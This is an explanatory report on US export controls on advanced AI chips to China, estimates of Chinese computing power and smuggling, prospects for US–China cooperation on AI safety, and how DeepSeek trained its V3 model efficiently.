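# Chip Export Controls and US–China Cooperation on AI Safety

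## What the chip controls restrict, and what cooperation on AI safety would involve

Chip export controls are United States rules that require a licence to supply China with advanced AI chips, or with the machines and memory used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, so an international effort to reduce the dangers of those systems (loss of human control, help with biological or cyber weapons, accidents in military use) would miss much of the problem if either country stayed out. Critics of the controls think they make joint efforts less likely, while defenders think they do not, or even that they give China a reason to bargain.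 Much of that dispute depends on technical and legal details.

### Why AI needs so many chips, and who supplies them

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers. Training or running one consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding the results. Each operation is simple, but training a leading model of 2023 took somewhat more than 10^25 of them, and later models have taken more. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video-game images, does thousands at once. Today's AI chips descend from GPUs.

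Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, depends on both the number and the quality of the chips. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used for comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usually used in training. At full speed, one H100 would need 10^10 seconds, or about 320 years, to train the 2023 model. Ten thousand would need about a month, allowing for the roughly 60% of their speed that real training runs lose, largely to waiting for data. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes large numbers of chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the controls, the consultant Jimmy Goodrich spoke of data centres that may one day hold millions of chips.

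Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those used outside China but don't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's. It depends on chip-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands and on other tools from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the memory. China has its own designs, the best known being Huawei's Ascend line, but its factories lack the most advanced foreign machines. This narrow supply chain makes the controls possible, and similar controls would not work on software because anyone can copy it.

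### Chips, equipment and memory

Limits on finished chips take effect quickly, because a Chinese company that can't buy H100s will have fewer chips next month than it otherwise would. Limits on chip-making equipment take years to have an effect. They don't reduce the stock of chips China has now, but they hold back the factories that might one day make Chinese replacements for American chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor that delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Without it, a company can't make a competitive AI chip, even with a good processor design and a factory to make it. American hardware controls covered the processor but did not cover HBM until December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

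Much of the equipment and most of the memory come from outside the United States. BIS controls them through the "foreign direct product rule", which gives the agency authority over foreign-made items produced with American technology, software or equipment. The December 2024 version can also cover a foreign chip-making machine that contains a single American integrated circuit, and BIS told exporters to presume that every such machine contains one.

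Exporters can apply for a licence, so the controls are not a flat ban. Their chances depend on the standard officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant has an exceptional case. Under "case-by-case review", the outcome is open. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, that are subject to separate licence requirements.

The rules use total processing performance (TPP) to define which chips are too fast. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. In the official example, reproduced by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so without multiplying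 by bit length, a maker could change a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 7 October 2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips and for items going to Chinese supercomputers. It also announced them for equipment going to factories in China that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories of this kind faced a presumption of denial. The rules also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence, and took effect in stages by 21 October.

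The 2022 limit covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS closed this gap with new rules on 17 October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the rules replaced link speed with "performance density" (roughly, TPP divided by the area of the chip), added more equipment, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale. They also covered companies with headquarters in China wherever those companies operate. In response, Nvidia made another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory.

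The package of 2 December 2024 restricted items further up the supply chain. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announces controls on 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software tool, the first controls on HBM, and 140 additions to the Entity List.

The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 was an attempt to govern AI chips worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers of countries: close allies with few restrictions, a middle group whose applications would normally succeed, and China and others under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the "weights" (the numbers that make up a trained network) of some advanced models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration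 announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The older controls on China stayed in force throughout.

In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. TPP does not measure memory speed, which is important to the chip's usefulness. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls, notes that the H20 matters for inference, the running of finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed. In July the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that in return the US government would receive 15% of the revenue from those sales.

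At the end of August 2025, BIS withdrew an exemption that had let a few foreign chipmakers equip their factories in China without licences. In September, its Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed organisations, but within two months BIS postponed the rule to 10 November 2026 because of trade talks with Beijing. The postponement is a clear case of issue linkage, in which progress on one subject depends on concessions in another. The two governments have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

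The largest loosening concerns the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips below a TPP of 21,000 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on these terms:

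- Memory bandwidth must also stay under 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the rule now counts what TPP leaves out.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the shipments of that product to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that American buyers will face no delay and that the sale will not divert factory capacity from them.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.
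- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, before export.

Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the last condition means the chips must pass through America on their way to China, and they are subject to a 25% tariff when they arrive in America, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The policy applies only to buyers inside China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Beijing has also restricted H200 imports, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

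BIS released its newest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It deals with remote access, which means renting time on chips in a data centre abroad instead of buying and importing them. Chinese companies had rented a good deal of compute this way in Southeast Asia, apparently legally. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned some of these rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many of the companies involved.

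A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows gives or will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Data centres that share workloads count together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is 757 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and 94 such servers stay under the threshold. For Nvidia's newer B300, at about 54,000 TPP each, the limit is 222 chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

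By the earlier arithmetic, 757 H100s would take a little over a year to train the 2023 model. The threshold leaves room to experiment or to serve a modest number of users, but rules out training anything near the frontier in one place abroad without a licence.

The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out the remaining terms. Suppliers must obtain a data centre's checks on its customers, and a refusal to provide them counts as a warning sign that can block the sale. Data centres already selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence unless the recipient is American. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because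 chips there have never left the country. It also formally deletes the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What officials say the controls are for

The October 2022 announcement gave military reasons (weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions, autonomous systems) and cited human rights abuses. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had stated a broader aim when he called on the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that BIS repeated the phrase in its public briefing on the new rules. By December 2024 BIS explicitly named two objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry. The H200 policy added a commercial motive. Jeffrey Kessler, the head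 of BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Those aims are not fully compatible, and the differences matter for diplomacy. A government can tell a rival that it is withholding weapons technology and still talk to it about other things, but it is much harder to present an effort to slow the rival's AI development as a narrow measure. American officials argue that civilian and military technology are hard to separate in China, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army access to commercial advances. The Cairo Review disputes this and describes the leading Chinese AI companies as civilian firms with little or no link to the military. The controls still have some overlap with safety policy. One danger BIS cited in 2024 was that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear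 weapons, which is also one of the main things safety researchers test for.

### Five steps of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean a meeting or a treaty with inspectors. It helps to separate five steps, roughly in order of difficulty.

Dialogue is the easiest form of cooperation. Officials explain which risks worry them and how their own rules work. They need to reveal almost nothing, and each side only has to trust that the other isn't meeting purely for show or to gather intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions one example, an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks that came out of the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026.

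Incident warnings require more trust. For example, one government would tell the other that thieves had taken a dangerous model, or that an AI agent was spreading through networks beyond its owner's control. One precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a warning reveals a weakness when the sender is especially vulnerable, so the sender has to trust the receiver not to exploit it. The receiver also has to believe that the warning is true.

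Shared testing practice means common methods for checking whether a model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or deceive the people supervising it. The difficulty is as much technical as political, because a good test for dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and a rival could learn from the results what a country's best models can do. The two sides could still usefully share methods while keeping results to themselves. Institutions for this already exist. The Cairo Review describes the network of government AI safety institutes that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the Chinese counterpart that debuted in Paris in February 2025.

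Political commitments are promises by leaders about what their governments will or won't do. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This step ranks fourth because a government would need a great deal of trust to give up some military advantage in reliance on that promise, since nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person made the decision. One could argue for ranking it lower, because a government can make a promise without giving up or disclosing anything.

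Verified limits are the hardest step. The two countries would agree to a cap, such as one on the size of training runs or on the compute in any one data centre, and each would check that the other was keeping to it. Checking means that verified limits need less trust than a bare promise, but each country would have to show the other where its large data centres are, how many chips they hold and something about what those chips are doing, without giving away military secrets or the designs of its models. Chips matter directly at this step because inspectors can count them, and a cap on compute would need a unit much like TPP.

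### The argument under test

The Cairo Review states the case against the controls in its strongest form, that American policy has already blocked progress on an international safety regime. Spelled out, the argument has several links:

1. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can obtain.
2. Chinese leaders and companies see this as an attempt to hold back their whole economy, and they come to distrust American proposals, including those about safety.
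3. They respond with more efficient methods and with self-reliance, China's policy of replacing foreign chips and equipment with its own.
4. Distrust prevents talks, or keeps them on the lowest steps.
5. When verified limits become urgent, China's AI is close to America's anyway and runs on Chinese chips that the United States can neither withhold nor easily count.

Defenders of the controls also start from the premise that less compute slows Chinese AI, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that slowing Chinese AI preserves the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. If the gap is large enough, American developers can slow down for safety without being overtaken, and Beijing has a reason to negotiate. Some proponents hope to bring rivals to the point where they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the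 world", a phrase that The Cairo Review quotes in order to reject it. On this view, Washington could also relax the controls in return for limits that it can check.

The defenders' case depends more on the first link than the critics' case does. If the controls barely reduce China's compute, the defenders' case fails, but much of the critics' case survives, because a policy can cause resentment without working. The critics have to show that the distrust comes from the controls and not from Taiwan, trade or military rivalry in general, and that it has changed what the two governments do. The timing of events in November 2026 is some evidence against the simplest version of their claim. BIS released the remote-access rule on the 16th, Trump and Xi met on the 19th, and the agreement on military AI came out of that visit. But the agreement includes no way to check compliance, and the critics'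 prediction applies most strongly to incident warnings, shared testing and verified limits, which require one side to show the other something it would rather hide.

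## How much the controls reduce the computing power available to China

In every published estimate, Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones. The estimates differ on the size of the gap because nobody keeps a full count, since smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies rarely name their customers. The share of the gap caused by the controls is even harder to estimate.

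Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that it ignores memory and software. Since memory is a weak point of Chinese chips, the unit probably overstates their performance.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and estimated the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who had not seen that number then estimated the total from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts with the work that Chinese AI has to do. Chatbots, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep about 237,000 H100s running around the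 clock. Chips assigned to such work are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so the work needs about 431,000 of them, and training adds 128,000. The analysis assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, and dividing the sum by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

This near-agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author's range for the last assumption is 10% to 30%. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

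Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, as reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"). The same study gives the United States about 16 times China's compute for AI training. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang puts the overall American advantage at roughly seven times. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the first covers only AI training.

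### Chips inside China

Legal imports were once China's main source of AI chips, and the A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally still work. H200 sales were supposed to reopen this source in 2026, but Beijing told companies to hold off on buying. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) called successful H200 shipments highly uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards, which fall just under the export limits.

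Some Chinese companies also design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. Until November 2026, those factories could export advanced chips to Chinese designers without a licence if the factories certified the orders themselves. BIS closed this route in the same rule that restricted remote access, and TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. No estimate shows how much computing power the route had supplied.

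The research group Epoch AI reviewed indictments and investigative reporting and found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its report *Diversion and resale* (2026) also accounts for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 660,000 and a 90% range from 290,000, roughly the documented amount, to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute.

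Evidence from 2026 suggests that the trade has continued. *Covert Compute*, a report by Kondi (2026) for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips that probably still reach Chinese users. One importer in the report, already under American scrutiny, had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. In November, Bloomberg reporters found bank filings in which a Chinese company had pledged a rack of 72 banned Nvidia chips, installed in a Shanghai data centre, as collateral for a loan. Their report, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive had once called such equipment too big to smuggle. A full rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

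Stockpiles matter most for memory. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. The others depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Huawei may not be able to keep up its current production if the stockpiles run out before Chinese memory factories expand.

Even with that help, production inside China is small. Using assumptions generous to Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei's output of computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The think tank expects the share to fall because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI similarly estimates, according to ServerNews, that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide.

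Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028. By then, though, Nvidia should get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei producing roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, giving it eleven times as much in total, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

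Chinese buyers face a shortage of chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports domestic supply of at most 3.5 million chips against demand for more than 5 million. These chips differ greatly in speed, so the counts can't be added to the H100-equivalents above.

### Chips rented abroad

Estimates of how much computing power China uses remotely vary widely because remote access leaves no import record in China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the true figure probably near the low end. The Institute for Progress estimated about 1 million for 2026, which is about 22% of the compute available to China on its rounded totals.

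ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) also puts the share at roughly a fifth, down from ChinaTalk's April estimate of more than a third. Most of the change seems to come from a larger estimate of the computing power that isn't rented. A third of April's total of 2.7 million is 900,000. The November article describes a rented pool of about 1.2 million, which at one-fifth implies a total near 6 million.

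Rented chips provide a larger share of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, which ChinaTalk estimates at a third, because they tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. They are also newer. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whose analysis ChinaTalk cites, found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the labs could only rent or smuggle.

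Distance makes training on servers abroad inconvenient but doesn't prevent it. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

The rented chips are concentrated in a few places, which helps regulators. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres with links to Chinese tenants, and by ChinaTalk's count about 94% of the compute at those sites is at three locations in the Malaysian state of Johor. Smaller or better hidden arrangements would not appear in this data.

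### Why the percentages differ

People quote figures of 2%, 4%, 7%, 22% and 90% in the same argument. These figures have different numerators and denominators, though people sometimes treat them as competing answers to one question.

The 7% is from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), which compares a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre. The figure measures how much compute Huawei has gathered in one place. The 2% is from the Institute for Progress, which estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cited the estimate in testimony in June 2026.

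| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| about 22% (ServerNews, from the Institute for Progress) | compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | all compute available to China |
| about 7% (Epoch AI) | one Huawei data centre | one American data centre |
| under 4% (ServerNews, from Epoch AI) | Huawei's output in 2026 | Nvidia's shipments in 2026 |
| 1–2% (Feith, from the Institute for Progress) | Huawei's output in 2026 | American output in 2026 |
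| nearly 90% (TrendForce) | Chinese-made chips | China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026 |

The 4% and 2% figures are easy to reconcile because Nvidia is not the only American supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is over 40% of the Institute for Progress's figure for all the compute available to China.

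Yearly output also differs from the total in use. China makes perhaps 2% as much compute each year as America does, but on the 16-to-1 estimate it has about 6% as much to train with, mostly because it also uses American chips. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's compute in 2027. TrendForce's 90% is consistent with this because it is a share of one year's market, not of the compute in use.

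Ownership also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If one of them rents chips to a Chinese company, a careless comparison could count those chips twice, once for the US because an American company owns them and again for China because a Chinese company uses them.

### What closing remote access would change

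No published source gives a full breakdown for late 2026, but a rough one is possible. Epoch AI put the smuggled chips it could document, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two sources by the end of 2025. Combined with the Institute for Progress's total, that gives, in millions of H100-equivalents:

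- legal imports and Chinese-made chips up to the end of 2025: 1.2
- smuggled chips up to the end of 2025, at Epoch AI's median: 0.7
- chips rented abroad in 2026: 1.0
- the remainder, which would have to be new supply inside China in 2026: 1.7
- total: 4.6

The 1.7 is a remainder, so it also includes any difference between the two organisations' methods. Huawei can't account for all of it, because the top of its estimated range, 160,000 B300s, is about 550,000 H100-equivalents when converted by TPP. Other Chinese chipmakers, graphics cards and further smuggling would have to supply the rest.

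If remote access closed completely, China's total would fall from 4.6 million to 3.6 million, a loss of 22%. If the new rule stopped only half of it, China would keep 4.1 million. The loss would grow over time, because the Institute for Progress expected rentals to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Without them, that year's total would be 6 million instead of 8.8 million, a loss of nearly a third. Chinese compute would still grow from today's level, but more slowly.

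These figures assume that Chinese companies find no substitute. They might rent computing power inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover, smuggle more chips, or persuade Beijing to let in H200s. Some companies would also lose more than others. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin interviews Paul Triolo, a consultant who thinks that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other developers do.

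ChinaTalk measures the effect by how much later China reaches a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, if the rule stops an additional 10% of the rented compute, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month, so the six months in the article's title correspond to stopping about half. The share that the rule will stop is the model's largest unknown and explains about half the spread in its results.

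China's total computing power is a poor guide to whether it can carry out any one project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that a country far behind in total computing power can still concentrate enough chips for a leading training run. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips in 2023, and China would have more than a hundred times that number even without rentals. But the number needed is rising, perhaps to millions by 2030, and a country that puts its best chips into one run has fewer left for experiments and for serving users.

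### Whether leakage defeats the controls

Critics of the controls can cite much of this evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had increased the compute inside China by more than half by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, treats smuggling as a central problem for any plan to extend the controls, since chips keep reaching banned countries despite wide restrictions. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the controls as expansive and of "diminishing effectiveness". If that is right, the United States suffers the diplomatic harm of a blockade without cutting off China's supply of chips.

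Defenders reply that the controls are sound in principle and that chips leak because enforcement is poor. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours tighter rules, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and lists loopholes among the reasons Chinese models are as close to American ones as they are. The best evidence for this reply comes from Malaysia, which began to require export permits after the US threatened to restrict chip shipments there. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so smuggling as a whole probably fell by less.

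Prices also suggest that the controls have some effect. Downing reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million on the Chinese black market. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would bring the Chinese price down towards the foreign one. At the black-market price, a buyer gets about a fifth as much compute for the same money. But the premium applies only to smuggled hardware, and companies that rented the same chips in Johor avoided it. Better enforcement could not have stopped those rentals, because the rules apparently allowed them.

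If defenders of the controls blame every failure on poor enforcement, no amount of smuggling could show that the policy doesn't work. A fairer test is whether the American government can keep leakage low for years with the staff and political pressures it actually has. The record so far is poor. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule vigorously, and worries about its exemption for systems that only recommend content. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, whose business relies heavily on recommending content. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a policy that could turn toward either robust enforcement or a transactional approach to China, and expects something in between, which would allow substantial leakage to continue.

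### What a world without controls would look like

Leaky controls can still reduce China's compute a great deal, but they don't explain the whole gap between China and the United States. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry lacks capital as well as compute. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. American companies would therefore probably have more compute even without the controls. The controls may have held down Chinese spending too, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise the money for them.

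Removing the controls would increase China's computing power and reduce America's, because chips are in short supply and most of those that don't go to China go to American customers. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on how many chips Chinese companies would want and how widely developers adopt 4-bit calculation, which Nvidia's newer chips support and the H200 doesn't. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

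Events in 2026 give reason not to read such numbers as forecasts. Washington did relax its H200 policy, but few chips arrived because the Chinese government didn't want its companies to depend on them. The controls may still have mattered, since Beijing made that choice after three years of American restrictions and might have chosen differently without them. The effect of the equipment controls is even less certain, because nobody knows how good Chinese chip factories would be by now if they could have bought the best foreign machines.

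The most direct evidence of unmet demand comes from licence applications that the House of Representatives disclosed in November 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had asked to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so approval would have increased China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents by about 24% if the two companies had bought every chip they asked for.

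## Whether scarce chips slow Chinese AI or make it more efficient

Chinese developers are months behind American ones, not the years one might expect if they have about a sixteenth of America's compute for training, as the Institute for Progress estimates. Critics of the controls say that companies short of chips learned to do more with the ones they had, so American policy produced more efficient competitors. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, made a version of this argument in October 2026. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Lea credits China's progress partly to researchers' skill at fitting models to the hardware they can get, and thinks this could weaken the restrictions.

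The usual evidence that scarce chips make Chinese AI more efficient is the model V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put its training cost at under $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours recounts. V3 is a good test of the argument because DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained the model.

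### How DeepSeek trained V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have slower links to neighbouring chips. Training spreads one model over many chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow links leave processors idle while they wait.

DeepSeek's largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the number of calculations. In an ordinary model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the whole network. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, most of which belong to small sub-networks called experts. The software scores how well each expert suits a token and uses the best eight, so only 37 billion parameters process each token. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chips that hold it become a bottleneck. To prevent this, the software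 slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A model of the same size that used all its parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as many operations as V3.

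This saving in arithmetic requires more communication between chips, because the experts are spread across them. DeepSeek used 64 chips in eight servers, and moving tokens between chips took about as long as the calculations. If each took one second and the chips did one after the other, a step would take two seconds, with the processors idle for half of it. DeepSeek's scheduling system, DualPipe, feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends, so a chip can calculate on one batch while it sends or receives another. The step would then take little more than one second.

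The engineers also reduced the traffic on the slowest links. Chips in the same server could exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second, but chips in different servers at only 50. The software therefore sends each token to at most four servers, and the faster internal links carry it to the experts there. Customised low-level instructions handle this communication with only 20 of each chip's processing units, which leaves the rest free to calculate.

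Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, normally stores two long lists of numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek compresses both into one much shorter list, stores that, and expands it when needed. This helps most when the finished model is serving users, but it also helped during training. The engineers recalculated the expanded lists instead of keeping them, which, along with other memory savings, let them avoid "tensor parallelism", which splits individual multiplications across several chips and needs very fast links between them.

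Finally, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large number can force the software to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. Its software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

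Only part of this is a response to the export controls. DeepSeek probably avoided tensor parallelism because Nvidia had slowed the links inside the server to satisfy the 2022 rules. But the slowest links, those between servers, were standard equipment that American data centres used too. The 8-bit arithmetic would have been just as useful on an H100. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, and DeepSeek had already used both that design and compressed attention in V2, the model before V3.

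The speed of the training run also suggests that most of the saving came from the model's design. DeepSeek's chips each performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's 16-bit speed. Ordinary training runs reach about 40%. The scheduling seems to have brought the restricted chips close to normal performance, while the mixture-of-experts design reduced the amount of computation.

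### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reports 2,664,000 chip-hours for V3's main training, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for final adjustments. The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million.

The company says this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Because it is a rental price for one run, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It doesn't appear to include the cost of creating the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3.

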